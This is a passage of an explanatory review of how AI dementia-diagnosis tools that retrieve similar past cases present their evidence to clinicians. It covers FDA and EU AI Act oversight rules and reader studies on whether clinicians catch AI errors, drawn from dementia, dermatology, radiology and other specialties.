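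A warning displayed whenever the best match scored below 0.6 would have appeared beside both errors and not beside the correct answer. It would have been especially useful for the patient with mild atrophy, because "no dementia" might lead a doctor to stop investigating. That doctor would have had other reasons for doubt, since the probability was only 54% and the closest case showed WMH rather than a normal brain.

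Three examples are very weak evidence that such a warning works. If similarity had nothing to do with accuracy, the one correct answer would still have the highest similarity a third of the time. A cut-off is also easy to pick after seeing the scores, and here any value from 0.58 to 0.95 would have worked. Even if the team had fixed the cut-off beforehand, catching two errors out of two would give a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 100% for the share of errors caught, by Wilson's formula.

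The examples may not be typical either, because the team chose them as illustrations. The paper's error table covers one version of VisTA, and every image classified as WMH in that table did show WMH. The noisy image that the system misclassified as WMH therefore probably comes from a different version or set of images.

A low score is a better reason for doubt than a high score is for confidence. VisTA's training pulls all images of MTL atrophy towards the same text, which may be why the top three scores for the obvious case differ by less than 0.004. A score of 0.96 could reflect little more than the system's high confidence that MTL atrophy is present. For a patient with vascular dementia and a small hippocampus, the system might retrieve the same three Alzheimer's cases with the same high scores, and the warning wouldn't appear.

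### Relevant cases beside a wrong diagnosis

The REMEMBER team found that reports with wrong diagnoses "surprisingly often" included cases with relevant abnormalities, such as a shrunken hippocampus or enlarged ventricles. They see this as a strength because such a report may still be clinically useful. That is reasonable if the doctor uses the cases only as a prompt to look at the hippocampus, but a doctor who uses them to check the diagnosis may miss the error because the cases look relevant.

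In Rennie and colleagues' data, MTL atrophy was almost as common in vascular dementia (57%) as in Alzheimer's disease (61%). Suppose a doctor considers the two diseases equally likely, then sees that the patient and all three reference cases have a small hippocampus. The probability of Alzheimer's disease should rise from 50% to only 52%:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.57) = 0.52

The doctor has confirmed that the finding is real and may feel much surer of the diagnosis, but has learned almost nothing about which disease the patient has.

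Checking for a high WMH load would help more, since the corresponding figures were 62% and 27%. Finding one lowers the probability of Alzheimer's disease from 50% to 30%, and not finding one raises it to 66%. This calculation ignores mixed disease and every other diagnosis, but it shows how much more a doctor can learn from a sign whose frequency differs between the likely diseases.

Other errors should be easier to notice. Many of REMEMBER's wrong predictions came with similar percentages for two or more diagnoses, and the retrieved cases had overlapping signs, such as white matter hyperintensities and medial temporal lobe atrophy. When the task was to tell dementia from no dementia, most errors were near the border between healthy people and those with very mild dementia. *REMEMBER* doesn't give the number of errors of each kind, so it is unclear how many would have looked convincing to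 a doctor.

### Displays that could expose errors

A report could show the most similar case for each plausible diagnosis instead of the three most similar cases overall. For the 78-year-old woman with a small hippocampus, it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Closest case with | Similarity | MTL atrophy | WMH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.94 | Severe | Few |
| Vascular dementia | 0.92 | Severe | Extensive |
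| No dementia | 0.71 | None | Few |

Her three most similar cases might all have had Alzheimer's disease, in which case the doctor would not have seen the vascular case at 0.92. Here the doctor can see that the two dementias fit almost equally well and that the WMH could help to tell them apart.

However, the comparison is biased against rare diseases. The closest of 60 Alzheimer's cases will usually resemble the patient more than the closest of 3 Lewy body cases, even if the patient has Lewy body disease, because there are more Alzheimer's cases to choose from. The display should therefore give the number of cases searched for each row.

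A report could also summarize the diagnoses of a larger group of similar past cases. With only three, one more or one fewer Alzheimer's patient changes the share of Alzheimer's cases by 33 percentage points. REMEMBER reports that retrieving more than three cases neither improved nor harmed performance, so developers could probably use twenty without making the predictions worse.

The summary needs to include the mix of diagnoses in the whole collection for comparison. In VisTA's test set, 52% of images show Alzheimer's disease. If a collection had that mix, finding Alzheimer's disease in 12 of the 20 nearest cases would be weak evidence, because 20 cases drawn at random would include at least 12 with the disease about 31% of the time. Eighteen of 20 would be much stronger evidence that the search had found a real similarity, though that similarity could still be a shared scanner or hospital.

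Each case should come with its reference standard, meaning how the diagnosis was established. "Alzheimer's disease, confirmed at autopsy two years after the scan, no Lewy bodies" supports a diagnosis far better than "Alzheimer's disease, according to a textbook caption". This adds one line per case, and a doctor can use it to give weak cases less weight without understanding embeddings. For most MINDset cases, though, the entry would be that the original source gave the diagnosis and one specialist checked the image against its description.

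Finally, a system could abstain, or give no diagnosis, when it is likely to be wrong. It might do so when no past case is similar enough, when two diagnoses have nearly the same score, or when the most similar cases have different diagnoses. It should give the reason, because a doctor might repeat a blurred scan if no case matched well, but order a test to distinguish two diseases if their scores were close.

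Suppose a system would misdiagnose 20 of 100 patients if it diagnosed them all, but it abstains on 30 patients, including 12 of those 20. Of the 70 diagnoses it gives, 8 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 11%. Doctors also lose 18 correct diagnoses. The patients without a diagnosis would probably include many with mild atrophy or several diseases, for whom doctors most want help. Doctors might also trust the remaining diagnoses more because the system had filtered them, and so miss more of the 8 errors.

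None of these displays would help if the embedding had lost the information that separates two diseases. They also make the report longer, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient might read only the diagnosis at the top. Developers would therefore have to find out which additions change doctors' decisions.

### The US test of independent review

US law has a test for whether clinicians can check software's advice, but it doesn't decide how the law treats systems that read scans. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

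1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decisions or recommends options.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

A system that reads MRI or PET scans fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if a doctor can check every step of its reasoning. The FDA's examples of devices include software that lists possible diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image. In another example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that uses the diagnosis, age and other details of someone with cognitive impairment to draft a treatment plan, but it would oversee that software as a device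 if it also analysed PET scans.

The same distinction could affect how developers build retrieval systems. Software that searched for past cases with findings similar to those a radiologist had written down wouldn't analyse an image, so it might qualify for the exclusion. PerFact also searches by sentence, but it writes the sentence from the scan, so it would be a device.

The fourth criterion is still a useful standard for judging a report. The guidance recommends that the software or its labelling describe:

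- the intended users and patients
- the information the software needs, and its required quality
- how the developers built and tested the software, including whether the data represent the doctor's own patients
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted data

REMEMBER's sample report gives a doctor very little of this information. Some of it could go in a manual, but a warning about a noisy scan has to appear in the patient's own report.

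A large training set isn't enough to meet the standard. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten hospitals or clinics recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't find out which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. A list of similar cases wouldn't show those factors unless the cases had influenced the recommendation.

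The FDA bases its reading of the criterion partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most important information first and making more detail available. For a dementia report, that could mean showing the closest competing diagnosis on the first screen and the other similar past cases on request. The guidance is not binding and doesn't specify what a device must show its users. A developer of scan-reading software can't avoid device regulation by making the software easier to check.

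### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

By contrast, the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight do cover software that reads scans. The Act classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this applies to the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software.

Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A doctor can hardly interpret "91%" correctly if nobody has explained what the number means. But the article doesn't prescribe a particular kind of explanation, so a developer could try to comply without showing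 any reference cases.

These high-risk requirements in the AI Act don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the meantime, AI medical devices still have to meet the EU's existing device rules. A separate date of 2 December 2027 applies to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as employment and education, rather than to regulated products.

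If a company puts a system on the market before the 2028 date, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear whether adding thousands of reference cases to a retrieval system would count as a significant change in design. The network would stay the same, but many patients could get different neighbours and, in a system that uses neighbour voting, different diagnoses.

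The rules could also change again before they apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for AI medical devices and applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. The Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's wider reform of the device rules, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the final law includes the Commission's change, how the device rules deal with human oversight will mainly determine what a dementia system must show a doctor in Europe.

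## Studies with clinicians who diagnose dementia

Regulators can require developers to make an AI's output checkable, but finding out whether clinicians catch its mistakes takes an experiment. The usual experiment is a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same scans with and without an aid. Researchers can compare how accurate, fast and confident the clinicians are in each condition, and how much they agree with each other. They can also measure the error detection rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the clinician's final answer corrects.

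### StateViewer's reader study

Barnard and colleagues tested StateViewer, the Mayo Clinic system that matches FDG-PET scans with those of past patients, only on distinguishing posterior cortical atrophy from Lewy body dementia. The two affect similar parts of the brain and are hard to tell apart by eye. Readers who used StateViewer had 3.3 ± 1.1 times greater odds of a correct diagnosis than those who used the standard workflow.

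The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a reader who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. The table shows how multiplying the odds by 3.3 changes accuracy, for several starting accuracies.

| Accuracy without StateViewer | Accuracy with it | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 83% | 1.4 times |
| 75% | 91% | 1.2 times |
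| 90% | 97% | 1.1 times |

These would be worthwhile gains, but they are much smaller than the publicity suggested. A Mayo Clinic press release described the result as "up to three times greater accuracy", and R&D World reported that clinicians made correct diagnoses 3.3 times more often. An odds ratio of 3.3 triples accuracy only if readers are initially right less than about 4% of the time, and even someone guessing between two diseases would be right about half the time.

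The estimate is also imprecise. If the ± 1.1 is a standard error, which the abstract doesn't specify, the true odds ratio could plausibly be below 2.

According to the press release, clinicians also read scans nearly twice as fast, though the abstract doesn't mention speed. Faster reading is useful if StateViewer directs attention to the right regions, but clinicians would also read faster if they simply accepted its answer.

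The effect would probably be smaller in everyday use. An earlier Mayo Clinic announcement describes this pair of diseases as ideal for demonstrating the benefits of machine learning, because the scans are so hard to tell apart. Readers have less to gain when a scan shows an obvious pattern. In a clinic, they would also have to consider the other syndromes, without being told which two to choose between.

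It is also unclear which part of StateViewer's display helped the readers, because the study compared the whole display with the standard workflow. The readers might have done just as well with the probabilities alone. To isolate the effect of the comparison with past patients, a study would need a group that saw the rest of the display without it.

The abstract does not report how many readers or scans the study included, or give a separate result for the scans that StateViewer got wrong. The accounts also differ on who the readers were. The abstract describes a radiologic reader study, while the earlier announcement refers to expert neurologists.

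Mayo neurologists have piloted StateViewer as a research tool, and doctors may discuss its output at a weekly case conference. In *2025 Research Highlights*, a Mayo Clinic post, Rethemeier says the tool is still early in its use and that an evaluation in clinical settings is planned.

### Six clinicians look at similar patients' histories

Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, asked clinicians about explanations based on similar patients. XAI stands for explainable AI. The team trained a network on MRI scans from 3,253 people to distinguish healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia. The Alzheimer's group included people with mild cognitive impairment that affected their memory.

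The system finds similar patients by comparing 81 measurements. Nineteen describe how strongly a brain region influenced the network's output, and the other 62 are volumes and thicknesses of brain regions. The team adjusted them all for age, sex, brain size and the scanner's field strength. Because most of the measurements describe anatomy, two patients can match closely even if the network relied on different parts of their scans. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture the network's whole decision process.

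They showed the clinicians three kinds of explanation:

- **Similar patients.** A chart shows how the ten most similar people scored on the MMSE, the short test of memory and thinking, over up to six years. It gives each person's original diagnosis but not their scans.
- **Risk groups.** The system assigns the patient to a "stable" or a "converter" group. MMSE scores fell by 0.02 points a year in the first and 0.54 in the second.
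- **Written findings.** The system lists regions that are abnormal on all the available measures, and grades each as mild, moderate or strong according to how far it is from normal.

The interviewees were four radiologists and two neurologists from a memory clinic, with more than ten years' experience on average. In sessions of about 60 to 90 minutes, the team introduced a case, showed the explanations one at a time and asked how useful each would be.

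| Explanation | What clinicians found useful | What they objected to or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients | Neurologists could use them to encourage patients to exercise, socialize or stop smoking | They could alarm patients, and one person's future is uncertain. Neurologists wanted tau PET, blood tests and genetics included |
| Risk groups | Neurologists could use them to brief colleagues and assess who might join a clinical trial | Explanations should contain only three to five key facts |
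| Written findings | They suited the way radiologists report scans | They should follow diagnostic guidelines and highlight regions relevant to the suspected disease |
| Heat maps | Little | Radiologists need a description of each region |

The neurologists valued the similar patients mainly for talking to a patient about the future. That is a reasonable use, but it is different from checking a diagnosis. Checking one with this display would be difficult because it has no scans to compare.

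Both professions wanted the system to take account of other conditions, such as depression, microbleeds and white matter lesions. The neurologists also asked for the likelihood of several diseases and a measure of certainty.

The brief explanations that clinicians preferred can mislead. The stable group included 63 of the 525 people with Alzheimer's dementia, or 12%. A doctor who saw only the word "stable" for one of these patients would get too hopeful a summary, while the ten individual histories might at least show how much outcomes vary.

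Singh and colleagues conclude that the explanations are promising for making diagnosis more efficient, and that the clinicians' assessments support this. The interviews are weak evidence of this, because nobody timed the clinicians or scored their diagnoses. The team also acknowledges that it interviewed only six neurologists and didn't choose them at random, so they may already have favoured explainable AI. The interviews are more useful as a guide to what to build and test.

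### VisTA's comparison with experts

The abstract of *VisTA* reports that the system's explanations "agreed strongly" with those of human experts. It does not give an agreement rate or the number of experts or explanations.

Some agreement between VisTA's explanations and an expert's is to be expected, because VisTA partly reuses descriptions that a specialist had already checked. If VisTA identifies MTL atrophy correctly, its text will resemble what an expert would write about that finding. But VisTA's main version chose the wrong type of abnormality for 13 of its 50 test images, and in those cases its text can hardly agree with the expert's. An overall finding of strong agreement could therefore hide these errors, which matter most for safety.

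Even a high agreement rate would not show that the explanations help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis. To test that, the team would have to ask the experts for their own diagnoses.

### Reports that compare a patient with healthy people

Researchers have more experience with an older kind of aid, the volumetric report. Software measures brain regions on an MRI scan and compares their sizes with those of a healthy reference population instead of individual patients. The report can therefore show that a hippocampus is unusually small, but it gives no example of a disease that could have caused it.

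*Deep learning‐based cortical thickness maps for diagnosis of neurodegenerative diseases* (Riedel, Bongratz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes six earlier studies with human readers. Hedderich led two (2018 and 2020), and Vernooij (2018), Pemberton (2021), Zaki (2022) and Rudolph (2024) each led one. The table shows the effects on accuracy and confidence separately, with a dash where the summary has no confidence result.

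| Study | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hedderich 2018 | 74–83% without reports, 77–81% with them | Rose for one of three readers |
| Vernooij 2018 | With reports alone, fell for Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia. With reports and scans together, rose for Alzheimer's disease | – |
| Hedderich 2020 | Rose from 69% to 88% for one reader | – |
| Pemberton 2021 | Rose by more than 5% | No significant improvement |
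| Zaki 2022 | 83–90% with two software packages | No significant improvement |
| Rudolph 2024 | Area under the curve for Alzheimer's disease rose from 0.80 to 0.93 | – |

The reports probably help some readers diagnose some diseases, but Pemberton, Vernooij and Rudolph all found no improvement for frontotemporal dementia. The studies used different patients, software and measures of accuracy, so the table can't show which report works best.

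Vernooij's result is the most relevant to reference cases. Readers did worse with only the numbers, and better at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease when they could also see the scan. Clinicians might also do worse with a list of similar cases that has no images, such as the one in REMEMBER's sample report.

Studies also need to measure accuracy and confidence separately, because one can change without the other. In the 2018 study by Hedderich's team, one reader became more confident although the range of accuracy barely changed. If an aid makes doctors more confident but not more accurate, they may be less willing to order another test for a patient they have misdiagnosed.

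Later tools made the measurements easier to use. Rudolph (2024) reports that an AI tool cut processing time from 12–24 hours to under 5 minutes, and that it works inside the hospital's existing image archive. A radiologist can therefore have the measurements while still reading the scan.

### A 2026 study of cortical maps

Riedel and colleagues went on to test maps of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Thinning there can amount to less than a millimetre, which is difficult to judge by eye. The team used a network trained on scans of 25,338 healthy people. It repeatedly hides parts of a patient's cortex and estimates their normal thickness from the rest. The system then calculates a z-score for each point:

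z = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the measured thickness minus the estimated thickness, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that difference in healthy people. Suppose the cortex at one point measures 2.2 mm and the network estimates 2.8 mm, so r is −0.6 mm. If μ is −0.2 mm and σ is 0.2 mm, z is −2. The map colours each point by its z-score to show where the cortex is unusually thin.

Three readers assessed 50 people. Ten were healthy, and the other 40 had Alzheimer's disease, posterior cortical atrophy or one of two forms of frontotemporal dementia, with ten people per condition. The readers had practised on ten other cases. They knew each person's age and sex but not the diagnosis. The table shows how many of the 50 they correctly classified as healthy or diseased.

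| Reader | MRI alone | z-score map alone | Map and MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| Board-certified radiologist | 42 | 47 | 46 |
| Attending neuroradiologist | 47 | 49 | 46 |

None of the differences from MRI alone was statistically significant, but the study was too small to confirm even a useful gain. If the resident had diagnosed four more people correctly with the map and made no new errors, four changes in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in eight. All three readers were also already accurate with MRI alone, which left little room for improvement.

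Only the board-certified radiologist became significantly more confident with the maps, and only when telling diseased people from healthy ones. The radiologist also classified four or five more people correctly with the maps, so the extra confidence may have been justified, but the study can't establish that.

Agreement between readers improved more clearly. The team measured it with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For naming the disease, kappa was 0.32 with MRI alone, 0.79 with the z-score map alone and 0.48 with both. Greater consistency helps only if the readings are correct, and agreement alone doesn't show that they are, because three people looking at the same map can make the same mistake.

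Riedel and colleagues included only patients whose symptoms, MRI and FDG-PET scan fit the same diagnosis, and they excluded anyone with more than mild vascular changes, so the cases were unusually clear-cut. Memory clinics see many patients whose findings conflict, and a map is most likely to be misleading for those patients. The readers also assessed the combined images last, two to eight weeks after seeing the same people's scans and maps separately, so practice or memory may have helped them.

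### When assistance makes a reader worse

An average gain can hide harm to some patients. In *Prognostic value of Amyloid PET in Real-World Amnestic MCI* (2026), two readers interpreted 145 amyloid scans of people with memory-related mild cognitive impairment, with and without assistance. The researchers counted a reading as correct if it matched whether the person later progressed to Alzheimer's disease.

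In 18 cases, classifications differed between the readers or between the methods of interpretation. The first reader classified 9 of these cases correctly without assistance but only 2 with it, so this reader got at least seven cases right unaided and wrong with assistance.

This result doesn't show that assistance was harmful overall, because it covers only the 18 cases that had produced disagreement, and the aid may have had a different effect in the other 127. Progression is also an imperfect test of an amyloid reading, because someone can have amyloid in the brain and not develop symptoms during the study. Still, the result is a good reason to examine difficult cases separately instead of relying on the average.

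### Which studies measured error detection

None of these sources reports how often clinicians detected errors. Singh and colleagues didn't ask their clinicians for diagnoses. Riedel and colleagues did, but their maps show measurements, not a proposed diagnosis that a reader could correct. They could have measured something similar by including healthy people whose maps looked abnormal. In the amyloid study, one reader did worse with assistance in some cases, but the comparison doesn't establish whether the aid was wrong in those cases.

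The best indirect evidence concerns StateViewer. *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, a review, reports that users working with the program were more accurate than either the users or the program alone. If so, the users must have corrected some of its errors, because they could not otherwise have beaten it. But the review gives no figures, and even exact accuracies would leave the error detection rate open:

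combined accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

Here, a is the AI's accuracy, w is the share of its correct answers that clinicians wrongly reject, and d is the share of its errors that they catch. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and clinicians using it are right 92% of the time. If they never reject a correct answer, they have caught only 20% of its errors. If they reject 5% of its correct answers, they have caught 65%. Clinicians in the first case are mostly following the AI, while those in the second are checking it fairly well.

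Clinicians and AI seem to make different mistakes, which is necessary if they are to correct each other. *Automated differential diagnosis of dementia syndromes using FDG PET and machine learning* compared specialists with AI classifiers on 206 scans, using follow-up or spinal fluid tests to establish the diagnosis. According to the same review, the AI had higher sensitivity and overall accuracy, but experienced readers gave fewer false positives. The specialists read the scans without the AI's help, so the study doesn't show whether they would have rejected its false positives.

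A newer study may leave the same gap. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026) describes a reader study of AI software for amyloid PET. The study's two primary outcomes are the changes in readers' sensitivity and specificity when they use the software. Suppose readers detect 80 of 100 amyloid-positive scans unaided and the software detects 90. If the readers copied the software, their sensitivity would rise by 10 percentage points, but they would miss the same ten scans it missed.

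## Studies of similar-case displays in other specialties

Researchers have shown similar or typical cases to clinicians who diagnose skin lesions, lung diseases and sore throats, and to sonographers who estimate the age of a fetus. Some of these experiments isolate the effect of the cases, which no dementia study has done. It helps to separate clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right, their accuracy when it is wrong, and their trust or confidence, because a display can improve one of these and worsen another.

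### Similar images of skin lesions

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology residents. The readers chose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin lesions, first without help and then with one of four aids. One aid gave the AI's percentage for each diagnosis. Another used cosine similarity to find the stored images most like the lesion, and showed four for each of the seven diagnoses. The other two gave the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant, and the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

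The AI's percentages raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the similar images did not improve it. Readers spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, 4.6 seconds with the percentages and 5.6 seconds with no aid. They could enlarge the small similar images to compare them with the lesion, but did so less and less as the study went on.

The comparison was somewhat unfair because, although the same network produced both aids, readers could see its answer in the percentages but had to work it out from the 28 pictures. The result therefore shows that similar images are a poor substitute for an answer, though they might still help someone check one. It is also a reason for caution about showing the closest case for every plausible diagnosis, because this display did almost that and readers lost interest in it.

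Tschandl and colleagues also tested wrong advice on 155 readers by altering the AI's percentages so that a random incorrect diagnosis ranked highest. These readers had gained a median of 9.5 points with the correct percentages but lost a median of 6.3 with the altered ones. Readers at every level of experience did worse. The team didn't repeat this test with similar images, so it is unknown whether the images would have protected readers from the wrong advice.

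Experience did affect how readers used good advice. The least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their first answers, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained about 13 points when they were unsure of their first answer but nothing when they were confident.

### Typical chest X-rays beside right and wrong advice

A 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) measured how often they corrected wrong advice when they saw a typical case. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had proposed, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

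| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray of the proposed disease |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The 23.6% and 26.1% are error detection rates, so physicians in both groups failed to correct about three-quarters of the wrong advice. The small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The difference for right advice is more reliable. When the AI gave the right diagnosis, physicians who saw the typical X-ray were more likely to end up with a wrong one.

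If the AI is right 75% of the time, these figures give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Taken at face value, typical X-rays would be the better choice only if the AI were right less than 25% of the time.

The error detection rate also depended on the case. When the AI mistook pneumonia for congestion in the blood vessels of the lungs, 14 of the 24 physicians with a typical X-ray corrected it. When it missed a rib fracture and reported a nodule instead, only 2 of 31 did. Many physicians failed to diagnose that fracture even when the AI correctly reported it, so they had little chance of finding it when the AI reported a nodule.

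The experiment's design limits what it can establish about reference cases. No group received advice without an explanation, so the typical X-ray might still have been more helpful than no explanation. The X-ray also always showed the disease the AI had proposed, so when the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia, the physician saw a real case of pneumonia and never an example of the disease the patient actually had.

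Physicians adopted the AI's advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the advice, so asking which display they preferred wouldn't have revealed the difference. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with a box only if the AI reported low confidence, while other physicians did better with one only if it reported high confidence.

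### Faster reading of lung scans

Diffuse lung diseases are more like dementia than a single skin lesion is, because they spread through much of the lung and often look alike on computed tomography (CT). *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022) tested retrieval with eight radiologists on 108 chest scans. Each radiologist read 27 scans without the system and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different ones with it. The radiologist drew a box around an abnormal area, and the system searched 6,542 past scans for similar areas, named the likely patterns, and listed diseases that can cause them, with links to Radiopaedia.

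Reading time fell by 31.3% after adjustment for the reader and other factors. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that "overall" accuracy rose from 34.7% to 42.2%, which was not statistically significant, but the detailed results show that these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up.

| Readings | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
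|---|---|---|
| Radiologist looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| Radiologist looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points both in readings with a search and in readings without one, but by only 1.8 points across all readings. This can happen because radiologists tend to look things up when a scan is difficult. Once the system made searching easy, they probably also searched when a scan was only moderately difficult. That would add easier scans to the first group and leave only the easiest in the second, raising average accuracy in both even if nobody diagnosed any scan better than before.

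Radiologists saved the most time when they looked something up. The system therefore seems to have made searching faster without improving the diagnosis much. It also didn't propose a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether similar cases help radiologists notice when a system's diagnosis is wrong.

Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, tested a similar product from Siemens. Two residents diagnosed the same 14 patients without retrieval and, six weeks later, with it. Their combined score rose from 10 of 28 correct readings to 13 of 28, with one resident improving from 5 to 8 and the other staying at 5. The residents reported high confidence in 9 of the 28 readings both times, but low-confidence readings fell from 13 to 8.

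The study's abstract reports larger gains, with accuracy rising from 35.7% to 53.6% and high confidence from 32% to 50%, but these figures compare the first session with a later one on different patients. The residents had already reached both of the higher figures the first time they saw those patients, when they could choose whether to use retrieval, so the second set of scans may have been easier. The abstract also concludes that retrieval reduces interpretation time, but the residents' total time on the patients they read twice didn't change significantly. They spent about 50 seconds less looking at the scan and 50 seconds more on research.

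An expert radiologist who used the system found its results relevant in 27 of 28 cases. When the residents had to use it, they found its results relevant in only 11 of 28 readings. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers have more trouble interpreting the retrieved scans. If so, the readers who most need help with a diagnosis may benefit least from seeing similar cases.

By contrast, an earlier study, *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, found large gains when three novices diagnosed 50 lung scans. Their accuracy rose from 18%, 28% and 44% without the system to 84%, 82% and 90% with it. However, the system also let readers narrow the list of diseases by clinical details such as smoking, and it included a textbook, which alone could have taught a great deal to someone who started at 18%.

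### Examples when the AI is always right

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared similar cases with other explanations more directly in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. They asked 121 clinicians to diagnose strep throat from smartphone photographs, randomly assigning each to one of three displays. All three displays gave the AI's performance figures, and one gave only these. The second added four example photographs, two with the same AI diagnosis as the patient and two with the opposite diagnosis. The third added bars showing how much signs such as redness and pus had contributed to the AI's diagnosis.

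Clinicians who saw the examples correctly ruled out strep in 90% of the patients without it, compared with 65% for those who saw the bars and 77% for those who saw only the performance figures. All three groups recognized strep in 60–62% of the patients who had it. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is weaker evidence for examples than it seems because the simulated AI never made a mistake. A display that persuaded clinicians to follow the AI blindly would have produced the best results. Each clinician also saw only two patients without strep in this part of the study. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested annotated X-rays and also gave physicians only accurate advice.

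Showing examples of both diagnoses is still promising. It gives the clinician something to compare the AI's answer with, and four pictures take much less effort to examine than 28.

### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus by looking at an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head to do this, so judging by eye was unfamiliar. The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first without help, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The AI was an adapted version of ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Hoffmann and colleagues had misled with altered bird photographs. Its explanations showed parts of training images that it had matched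 with parts of the new image.

The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the AI's estimate. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days. Adding the explanations lowered the clinicians' error to 14.3 days, but this change was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose slightly with the explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. This increase was significant, but some of it may have come from doing the task for the third time.

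The average hides large differences between people. Six clinicians did better with the explanations and four did worse, as these examples show.

| Change in average error with explanations | The clinician's view of the explanations |
|---|---|
| 7.1 days smaller | They showed where the AI was looking and increased trust |
| 7.1 days smaller | They suggested where to look but were sometimes completely off |
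| 0.2 days smaller | They were very confusing, and often bore no relation to the image |
| 4.4 days larger | They removed any interest in the AI's opinion |
| 4.6 days larger | It was interesting to see how the AI reached its answer |

The first clinician in the table agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing the explanations and 98% afterwards. Since the AI was usually more accurate than the clinicians, anyone who copied it more often would tend to improve. The clinician whose agreement fell from 97% to 69% got worse. In both cases the explanations may have changed how much each clinician trusted the AI in general, without helping them tell its good estimates from its bad ones.

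Nicolson and colleagues also tested for that ability. They counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the AI's estimate when it was better than the clinician's own, or did not move towards it when it was worse. The share of appropriate decisions was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but a hospital would learn who these clinicians were only after they had used the system.

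### Over-reliance and misplaced confidence

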